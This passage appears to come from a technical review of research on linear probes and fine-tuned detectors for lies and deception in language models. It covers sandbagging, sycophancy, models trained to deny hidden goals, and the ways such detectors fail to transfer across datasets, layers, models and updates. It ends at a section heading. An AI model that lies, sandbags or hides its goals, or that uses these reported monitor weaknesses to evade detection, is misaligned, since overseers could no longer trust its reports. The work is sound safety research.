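The case against truth probes began with tests on negated statements. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, which are small neural networks, for LLaMA 30B. They trained the classifiers on affirmative statements about several topics and tested them on negated statements about a topic left out of training, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They ran six tests, one at each of three layers for each of two topics, and the classifiers did worse than chance in five.

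Marks and Tegmark suggest how this can happen. Suppose that a model's activations contain one number for truth and another, larger one for whether the things in the sentence are closely associated, as Paris and France are. In affirmative statements, the two always agree. The difference of means for the first two rows of this table is (2, 6), and it gets both negated statements backward:

| Statement | Activation | Score with (2, 6) | Score with (2, 0) |
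|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

Training on all four rows gives the vector (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly. The association cancels out because each class contains as many associated pairs as unassociated ones. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, even to datasets with quite different grammar.

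Levinstein and Herrmann trained new classifiers on all the affirmative statements and 550 negated statements about companies, then tested them on the negated science facts. The classifiers still did surprisingly badly, even though they had seen the affirmative version of every test statement and many examples with "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue, without relying on negation, that people can confidently label a statement only if its truth is settled. Settled truths tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to say in public, and a classifier could score well by detecting any of these properties instead of truth. More data can rule out some of them, but not those that go along with confident labeling itself. Common misconceptions partly address this problem, because they are widely believed and researchers can label them false. The 2024 study used TruthfulQA,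 a dataset of common misconceptions, and concluded that 94.6% of the probes that transferred well measured more than how likely a statement was. But a reader of the post objected to some of TruthfulQA's labels, including its answer to a question about consciousness, which is similar to the problem Levinstein and Herrmann describe.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in reply, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, that when truth probes fail to generalize, the cause is the model rather than the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of the six topics in Bürger and colleagues' collection and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with the two Llama-2-7B models. They succeeded on four topics with the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. For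 the stronger models, the choice of probe made almost no difference.

The trend is convincing and agrees with Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes transfer better on larger models. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a very low standard that a probe could meet while ranking nearly half of the pairs wrongly. They also didn't test LLaMA 30B, so they haven't shown that a weak model caused the original failure. A model that treats a negated truth differently from a plain one may not have a single representation of truth for a probe to find.

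### Three datasets and five small models

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on one kind of data and tested them on others, but a full transfer table also requires training on each test set. A 2026 replication did this with three of their datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) on five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. It first reproduced the nine published AUROCs exactly from the scores Apollo Research had released. On new examples from the same dataset, the small models' probes had average AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 cross-dataset tests, the average was 0.468.

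The probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. The role-play examples are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers. Probes trained on sandbagging itself scored at least 0.99 even on the 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the answers contain some easily detected clue.

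The replication doesn't refute the original result, because it used different training data and much smaller models. Those models were also given replies written by the 70-billion-parameter model, and a small model may not represent another model's lie as a lie.

The choice of layer may also greatly affect the results. The replication used activations from about a quarter of the way through each model, to match the original. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) used a layer near the middle of one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the replication. Other settings may have differed too, but the gap is a reason not to draw conclusions about a model from a transfer table for one layer.

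Yoo and Skapars then asked whether the same training data could produce a better probe. They found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and searched for a small subset that transferred well. Using about 14 of these directions, a probe trained only on role-play reached 0.832 on sandbagging. They needed labeled sandbagging examples to choose the directions, so the score is an upper limit on what transfer could achieve. It still shows that the activations contained usable information that ordinary training had not identified. Based on a language model's descriptions of the directions, those the original probe relied on most seemed to concern surface features of the role-play dialogues.

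### Seven datasets of lies

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets. Four open models wrote the responses. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if the model says something different when it is under no pressure. Two of the datasets come from models that researchers fine-tuned to lie, for example by denying that they know the user's gender.

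Al Zami and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on each of six datasets, five of them from Liars' Bench, and tested each probe on all six. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the probe's own dataset and 0.732 on the others. Six of the 30 cross-dataset AUROCs were below 0.5. These results are much better than those for the small models, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.73 still misranks more than a quarter of pairs of positive and negative examples.

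In the hardest dataset, users ask a model whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reproduces one prompt in which the user says they are preparing a cyber-attack on the government. The model often denies knowing an answer that it gives correctly in other circumstances. A probe trained on Goldowsky-Dill-style instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.109 on this dataset at layer 20, the benchmark's usual choice, and 0.936 at layer 40.

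Three further results make the 0.936 less impressive:

- Simply checking whether the reply denies knowledge, without looking at the activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916, because 125 of the 139 lies are such denials.
- One in 40 directions chosen at random scored above 0.926.
- At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught none of the lies, because its scores for this whole dataset fell below the threshold.

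Random directions average an AUROC of about 0.5, but a single one can score far higher or lower if the texts in a dataset vary mainly in one respect that happens to match the label. In that case, an AUROC of 0.9 or 0.1 in a transfer table may be weak evidence of what the probe learned. This could apply to the reversed sandbagging scores on the small models. Their error bars were tiny, but error bars based on resampling the test examples don't measure how unusual the probe's direction is compared with random ones. The agreement across five models makes chance a less likely explanation, though all five were tested on the same texts.

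Al Zami and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to identically worded replies. The reply "I do not know the answer." was a lie 78 times and honest 112 times. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.779 on these replies, a little above 0.733, the score that one in 40 random directions exceeds. Wording therefore explains some of the probe's earlier success, but perhaps not all. The lies and the honest replies still followed different questions, so the probe may have detected a difference in subject matter.

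### Detectors fine-tuned to catch lies

A probe is a small classifier that leaves the model unchanged, so it might fail only because it is too weak. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) built a more flexible detector by training the language model itself to answer whether it had lied. This changes the model's weights, so these detectors are not probes, but the experiment has the same logic as a transfer test.

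The researchers first collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings designed to provoke lies. In some, the model contradicts facts, such as when it plays a family's publicist and denies a relative's criminal conviction. In the sandbagging settings, a model might play chess after being told it will be deleted if its rating rises too high. In other examples, the model sycophantically agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. The most unusual examples are false explanations. The model sees examples in which a star marks the correct answer, then a question with a star on a wrong answer. If it picks the starred answer and gives a reason that doesn't mention the star, the researchers count the explanation as a lie.

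To label a response, they asked the model the same question neutrally and under pressure and looked for a contradiction. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates, with access to the correct answers and other background, and changed about 25% of the labels. Many changes involved sycophancy, because the original method counted every change toward the user's view as a lie, even though adding a user's opinion to a prompt sometimes changes a model's answer more or less at random.

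Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types, using about 5,000 examples at a time, raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out half it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the original model whether it had lied. More training did not close the gap, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

Detectors trained on one type of lie failed on most other types, and combining types in training did not improve results on the types left out. Detectors transferred only between similar settings. One trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked on chess sandbagging, and detectors for one form of sycophancy worked fairly well on other forms. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and training on other lie types barely helped with sandbagging.

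Asking models directly about their lies is much simpler and often worked better. Qwen3-235B, a larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 this way. Models also did better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked whether they had. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that a model playing a role avoids breaking character, or that it can't observe why it gave an answer. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the process that chose the answer, a model that followed the star might not be hiding anything, and fine-tuning on the label would not teach it to report the cause.

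The experiment is limited because the researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added weights and did not test deception that arises in ordinary use. Their tests with the largest model were also inconclusive because it already did so well.

### Whether more datasets help

Other researchers have had more success with combining datasets. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA that was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model to judge the same answers gave 63%. Training on over 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar types of task to about 70%. An average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance, so variety mattered more than the amount of data. On Liars' Bench, Al Zami and colleagues trained on five datasets together instead of one at a time,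 which raised the average AUROC on the dataset left out of training from 0.732 to 0.850.

The most hopeful evidence comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026). They assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families and trained probes to recognize statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on AI agents secretly pursuing a harmful side task. Scores kept improving as the training set grew to its full size of about 153,000 examples, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one test suite. Training sets of every size drew equally from all 28 families, so the improvement shows the value of more examples, not of more families.

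They also tested eight models fine-tuned to have a hidden goal and deny it, seven of which came from earlier research. Two of these models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and honest from the other. A probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995, which no detector using only the denial's text could do. But the two models also have different weights, which could have contributed to the result. In a separate test within single models, the probe had to distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of other goals. It scored above 0.90 for five of the eight models.

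The labels may explain why Hollinsworth and colleagues succeeded where Hopkins and colleagues failed. A contradiction within a conversation is much easier to identify than a lie, and Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong. They also made the test data look more like the training data. Most training examples end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no, and they added a similar question and answer to each step of an agent's work before applying the probe. This is a sensible way to build a monitor, but it makes the result weaker evidence that one representation of deception covers every format, because it removes some of the difference in format. The two projects also used different models and kinds of detector, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

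A probe trained on several kinds of lies can detect all of them even if the model has no single representation of lying. Suppose honest statements have the activation (0, 0, 0), lies that flatter the user have (1, 0, 0), and lies about ability have (0, 1, 0). A probe trained only on the flattering lies uses the direction (1, 0, 0) and gives lies about ability the same score as honest statements. A probe trained on both kinds can use (1, 1, 0), which separates both from honest statements even though they share no direction. It would still miss a third kind of lie with the activation (0, 0, 1).

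In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on any of five types of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth, worked on the other four. These probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all five types and the sycophantic lies did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues correctly conclude that poor transfer doesn't prove that a general direction is missing. They also argue that models have both general and specialized truth directions. But they suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specialized ones, and steering a smaller model with the general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers, while most of the specialized directions strengthened it.

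### Surface cues, several kinds of lie, or disputed labels

Hopkins and colleagues think their detectors learned the surface form of each setting, because similarity between settings predicted transfer better than the category of lie did. Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe and the knowledge denials in Liars' Bench also suggest this. The most successful transfer in Hopkins and colleagues' experiment, between denying an ability to read pictures and playing chess badly on purpose, is ambiguous. The two settings look similar and are also the same kind of deception, since both hide what the model can do.

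Natarajan and colleagues favor the explanation that "deception" covers several different things. They trained 2,000 probes on instruction pairs, mostly for Gemma 2 9B, and varied the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. Someone who reuses Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' setup with new facts therefore keeps the instructions, which affected performance most.

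They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single alternative, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best deception type for each dataset, chosen afterward | 0.797 |

The probes in the last row were chosen by their test scores, and the best of many probes will score well partly by luck. To check this, Natarajan and colleagues chose a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so luck explains only part of the gain. In a harder test, they used new datasets that each contained one known type of deception. The probe for that type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked in the top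 three on eight, compared with about three expected by chance.

This supports using targeted probes, but it doesn't show that there are 16 separate kinds of deception. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, white lies and false alarms gave almost the same scores, with correlations of at least 0.84. Matching the probe to the type of deception, even with the best match chosen in hindsight, closed only about a third of the gap to probes trained directly on the test datasets. Those probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

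Ying and colleagues provide better evidence for distinct kinds of lie by comparing models before and after they were trained as chat assistants. Probes trained on true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version. The probes were trained on the same statements for both models, so artifacts in those statements can't easily explain the drop. The chat training seems to have changed how the model represents sycophancy.

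Disputed labels could also explain failed transfer. In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and they label a *true* statement as the lie because it violates the user's expectations. A probe that tracks literal truth perfectly would get all of these labels wrong. Natarajan and colleagues found a similar conflict in a scenario where the model speaks for Boeing and has instructions to protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged a truthful admission as deceptive, perhaps because the admission departed from the model's role.

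Hopkins and colleagues' labels remain uncertain even after the review. They chose GPT-5 as the judge because it agreed most with one human annotator, but the comparison used at most ten examples per category. Agreement ranged from 100% for sycophancy to 60% for games, with 70% for false explanations. The review changed 46% of the labels for one form of sycophancy. The researchers also instructed the judge to count omissions and half-truths as lies and not to infer intent, although they define a lie as a statement that the model knows to be false.

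Random label errors alone can't explain the main result. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would score only 0.75. The detectors scored 0.95 on the types of lies they were trained on, so at most 5% of those labels can be random errors. The remaining errors would have to follow a pattern that a detector can learn, such as labeling every agreement with the user a lie. A detector that learned this pattern would do well on sycophancy but fail on other lies, as it would if it had learned a surface cue.

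One experiment could separate surface cues from distinct kinds of lie. Researchers would need two kinds, such as flattery and denials of ability, and would write each of them both as multiple-choice answers and as free conversation. They would train a detector on multiple-choice flattery and test it on two other sets:

| Test set | If detectors learn surface cues | If the kinds of lie are distinct |
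|---|---|---|
| Flattery in free conversation | fails | works |
| Multiple-choice denials of ability | works | fails |

If the detector failed on both, both explanations could be right. Most existing tests change the format and the kind of lie together, so they can't separate the two explanations. Tests should also include a text-only baseline and random directions, since either can score well on a dataset with a strong clue to the label.

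Testing the effect of disputed labels requires several independent judgments for each example, including some from people, and a separate check of what the model believes. Researchers could then measure the transfer gap, the difference in scores between familiar and unfamiliar types of lie, on all the examples and on only those where every judge agrees. Scores would probably be higher on the undisputed examples because clear lies are easier to detect, so only a smaller gap would suggest that disputed labels had widened it. Hopkins and colleagues have published their datasets, so others could run this comparison without collecting new lies.

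## Moving datasets and probes to other models

Researchers reusing earlier work on a new model may move the texts, the labels, and a probe trained on an older model. The texts are easy to move, since any language model can process the same sentences. The labels carry over if they describe only the text. For example, "Paris is in Japan" is false whichever model processes it. A label such as "lie" also describes the speaker, so researchers must check it for each model. Probes are the hardest to move, because their weights apply to particular activations in the model they were trained on.

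A finding from one model may not hold in another, even when both are tested on the same texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes correctness probes trained the same way on the same three datasets in a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model. In Llama, probes tested on a dataset they were not trained on kept 81% of their lead over always guessing the most common label. In Gemma and Qwen, such probes did worse on average than that guess. Someone who tested only Llama could easily have concluded that language models in general have one signal for correctness.

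### Labels that depend on what the model believes

Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* (2026) that a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. The model may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. The words are the same in all three cases, so reading them isn't enough to choose the right label.

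*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the problem of telling deception from habit with a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously skeptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can run similar experiments on a language model by changing the prompt and checking whether its behavior changes as it would if the model were planning to deceive.

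They also point out that a model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions within a fiction, and that a prompt can change what a model believes, which would make a false answer honest. The second problem affects the labels in Liars' Bench and in Hopkins and colleagues' data, which come from comparing a model's answers with and without pressure. The comparison works only if the model believes the same thing in both conversations.

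### Checking the belief

Cooney and colleagues used several checks, some for models prompted to lie and others for models trained to lie:

1. **Check the answer key.** They had a language model remove trivia questions with incorrect or multiple answers.
2. **Ask neutrally.** They kept a question only if the tested model answered it correctly without any pressure to lie.
3. **Read the reasoning.** For trained models that write out their reasoning before answering, they discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.
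4. **Test the belief indirectly.** They gave some of the trained models new tasks in which the belief was useful but nobody asked about it.

The fourth check is the most informative. One model was trained to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it has to choose between the masculine "allé" and the feminine "allée". A model that had only memorized the denial would not be expected to favor the feminine form.

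The first check matters because a wrong answer key can cause a true answer to be labeled a lie. One of the datasets in Liars' Bench puts models under pressure on questions about hazardous subjects. Cooney and colleagues used a model trained not to refuse requests to review the source of these questions, and it flagged about 30% of the questions as having an incorrect, ambiguous or missing answer. It disagreed with the marked answer for 34% of the samples labeled as lies, compared with 13% of those labeled honest. They don't know how much this affected earlier results, but the concentration of errors in one class is worrying.

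Because models know different facts, the second check leaves each one with a slightly different set of questions, so a difference in their scores may partly reflect the questions.

Asking the model about itself is not a reliable substitute for these checks. The ordinary chat version of Llama-3.3-70B, which nobody had trained to hide anything, answered "yes" when asked if it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked if it had a secret one. It also falsely confessed to each of four specific behaviors, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Researchers had previously used this version of Llama to build many of the models they trained to lie.

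### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For three families, the creators had checked only that the deceptive behavior occurred. The creators of one wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The best evidence was for models with a secret belief about the user's gender, but one version trained to believe that the user was female still assumed a male user in 23% of new tests. The other models may still have held such beliefs, but without better evidence, a detector's success or failure on them is hard to interpret.

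They then trained 13 models based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each states its belief in its reasoning and denies it in its answer. Besides the gender models, some secretly promote themselves, some invent citations, and some do badly on math problems in English but not in other languages. On the indirect tests, the gender models acted on their belief 60% of the time in the older Qwen version and 78% in the newer one. On 94% of new problems, the math models reasoned about underperforming.

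They tested three detectors that use activations or output probabilities, training each one separately for every model. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest responses, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
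| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on trained-in lies. The first probe's AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, but its balanced accuracy of 0.52 is not, so some of the loss comes from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses, and on these models it evidently no longer separated lies from honest answers.

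To test whether training caused the drop, they gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction instead. The first and third detectors stayed near chance, so they seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training weakened it.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning along with the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, which partly accounts for the score. They acknowledge that the problem is circular. Proving that a model holds a contrary belief is itself a form of lie detection, so a verified dataset can contain only lies that some method already detects. It can't include lies from a model that conceals its belief everywhere, which is the case safety researchers worry about most.

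Results were more encouraging for prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues used the same set of lie-inducing prompts on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Researchers can therefore reuse texts across very different models, as long as they check the labels and retrain the detectors.

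### Why an unchanged probe uses the wrong numbers

Reusing an old probe would save the work of retraining, but two models can store the same information in different coordinates. Suppose that the activations of model B are related to those of model A by

h_B = A h_A + b,

where A is a matrix that can be inverted and b is a fixed shift. If the probe's weights are w, its score in model A is wᵀh_A. Substituting h_A = A⁻¹(h_B − b) gives

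wᵀh_A = (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀh_B − wᵀA⁻¹b,

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. To give the same scores in model B, the probe needs the weights A⁻ᵀw, and its threshold has to allow for the constant at the end.

The four sentences from the first section show what happens otherwise. Take a probe with weights (1, 0), which uses only the first number, and a threshold of 2. Let model B's activations be model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x):

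| Sentence | Model A | Score with (1, 0) | Model B | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | (3, 1) | 3 | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 |
| true | (5, 1) | 5 | (−1, 5) | −1 | 5 |
| false | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| false | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In model B, the unchanged probe classifies every sentence as false, and its AUROC is 0.25. It now uses model A's second number with the sign reversed. If that number tracks final punctuation, as in the earlier example, the probe now detects punctuation instead of truth. Correcting the weights to (0, 1) restores the original scores.

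If model B's activations are a rotation of the original model's, the probe's weights rotate the same way. But if model B doubles the first activation value, the probe's first weight must be halved to keep the score the same. A difference-of-means steering vector is a difference between activations, so its first entry doubles. If an invertible matrix A maps the original model's activations to model B's, probe weights w become A⁻ᵀw and steering vectors v become Av. A researcher who transforms both by the same rule will generally get one of them wrong.

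Real models need not be related by any such formula, but Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove one case in which they are. If two models of the same width give identical outputs for every input, then under some technical conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible matrix and a shift. They also prove an approximate version for models that nearly agree. Neither result covers the middle layers, where researchers often place their probes.

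The layer has to match too, because Henry found that concept vectors change direction between the layers of a single model. Noise alone would have produced an average cosine similarity of about 0.970, far above what Henry measured. A probe moved to another layer of the same model can therefore fail for the same reason as one moved to another model.

### Transfer between related models

A model trained further from an existing one starts with the same coordinates, so a probe from the original is more likely to work on it unchanged. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests this with four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. For each one, the study trains a probe to recognize unsafe requests from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and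 "How can I kill a person?" It then tests the unchanged probe on two successors of each base model, the developer's chat version and a distilled version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. These changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728.

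In the distilled models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. If a 30-degree turn were the only change, an unchanged probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the classes. The probes kept 88% to 98% of what a newly trained probe achieved. Part of the turn was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's output. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts. The angle between two models' concept vectors is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe trained on one will work on the other.

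A probe can also transfer well and still detect the wrong thing. On OR-Bench, a second set of prompts, the base probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier, and their scores again changed little on the successor models. But they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful, so the probes that transferred were partly detecting alarming language.

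When an unchanged probe fails on a new model, the model may still represent the concept in other coordinates. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations. In the toy example, the direction (1, 0) is half the difference between the activations for the first true sentence, (3, 1), and the first false one, (1, 1). Applying the same weights to model B's activations for those sentences gives half of (−1, 3) − (−1, 1), which is (0, 1), the corrected probe. This method transfers a short list of texts and weights instead of a list of 4,096 numbers. Leask and Al Moubayed found that simple transformations of this kind partly explain some failures of transfer from base to fine-tuned models.

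Models of different sizes usually have activations of different lengths, so using one model's features in another requires some kind of translation, even within a model family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trains a map between the activations of two models from one family. On average, features chosen in the first model worked for probing the second without retraining the probe. Steering was less reliable. Vectors that make a small Gemma model answer in another language transferred well to a larger one for some languages and poorly for others.

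### Transfer between unrelated families

Unrelated models don't share a coordinate system for their activations. The vectors that detected sleeper agents, for example, worked across models with different hidden goals but not across different base models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) get around this by describing each text by its similarity to 300 to 600 fixed "anchor" texts. They run the anchors through both models, replace each activation with a list of its angles to the anchors' activations, and train the probe on those angles.

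A rotation changes every activation but none of the angles between them. In the toy example, the angle between (3, 1) and (1, 1) is 26.6 degrees, and so is the angle between their rotated versions, (−1, 3) and (−1, 1). Stretching in one direction would change the angles, so the method works only to the extent that the two models arrange texts similarly. Bakker and Louizos avoid matching layers by joining the activations from all of a model's layers into one long list before measuring angles.

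They tested the method on six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the last column, the probe comes from another model, chosen by how well it worked on the remaining ones:

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Angle probe, same model | Angle probe, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct answer, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
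| Correct answer, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

Bakker and Louizos report that probes moved to another model keep at least 85% of their advantage over chance on average, but the share varies widely between datasets. The probes kept all of their advantage on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only (0.731 − 0.5)/(0.891 − 0.5), or 59%, on TruthfulQA. Transfer could fail even when a probe trained on the new model did well. The six models include two Llamas and three Qwens, so some of the successes may come from moves within a family.

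The safety results are more convincing evidence than the MMLU results that models represent their own behavior in similar ways. In the safety test, each model wrote its own responses and a separate safety model labeled them, so each model had its own set of labels. The correct answer to an MMLU question is the same for every model, so a probe could transfer by relying on a clue in the question's wording instead.

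Another approach is to learn the translation directly. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network for each of 42 ordered pairs of models to predict one model's activations from the other's. The training set had about 1,000 ordinary conversations and needed no concept labels. Each predicted layer could combine several of the other model's layers. They then applied one model's hallucination probe to activations translated from the other:

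| Direction | Learned layer map | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 0.683 | 0.647 |
| Larger to smaller model | 0.658 | 0.654 |
| Smaller to larger model | 0.693 | 0.664 |

The learned map had the highest AUROC in every group, though its lead in the second group was within the margin of error. Scores below 0.70 are still too low for a reliable detector. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Bakker and Louizos, whose tasks were different and in some cases probably much easier.

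### How datasets and probes age

Developers keep updating models after probes have been trained for them. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four safety-related concepts in two models and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Storing the weights with less precision lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with drops this large in 57% of tests across all updates, compared with 8% for probes that separate safe from unsafe requests.

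These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect transfer to distilled and chat models. The datasets may explain part of the difference. Duan's most stable probes were also trained on XSTest, and the two papers agree where they use the same prompts. The losses are larger on other concepts and datasets. The papers also use different layers and tokens, so this explanation isn't certain, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a privacy probe will still work after a model update just because an XSTest probe did.

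Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. In a smaller set of tests, Duan also realigned the new activations with the old ones without labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

A probe's threshold can fail even when its rankings stay the same. If an update only shifts the toy activations by (−2, 0), every score falls by 2, and the old threshold of 2 now rejects a true sentence. Similarly, after distillation the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming requests, up from 29–42%, though the AUROCs barely changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore recommends checking a probe at its actual threshold after every update. Resetting the threshold on harmless texts works only if they resemble the texts used to validate it.

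The same text can also test something different in a new model. A base model continues a plain statement such as "The city of Paris is in France", but a chat model's format requires the sentence to be either the user's message or the assistant's reply. A probe may then detect whether the model agrees with the user or whether it agrees with its own earlier statement, and training as an assistant can make these differ. The base and chat versions that Ying and colleagues compared differed in this way on sycophantic lies. The transfer tests on distilled and chat models avoided the issue by giving every model raw text, which keeps the comparison consistent but doesn't test chat models in the format people use.

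Written reasoning also changes the test. If a method looks at the first word of the answer, researchers have to decide what to do with the several hundred words of reasoning before it. Cooney and colleagues' classifier based on unrelated questions needs an immediate yes or no, so they couldn't train it for models whose reasoning can't be switched off, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. They also used a judge that reads the reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen 3.6 27B received the same kinds of instruction to lie, and the judge's balanced accuracy on those lies was 0.53 for Llama, which answers without written reasoning, and 0.95 for Qwen, which wrote down what it was doing.

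## Whether interpretability benchmarks rank methods correctly

Researchers also reuse whole benchmark suites, mostly to compare methods. Sometimes a large suite corrects a mistake. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that classifiers built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did slightly better than ordinary probes. They used a single biology dataset and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. When Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar comparison on their collection of 113 datasets, SAE probes won only 2.2% of the time.

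### Probes on 113 datasets

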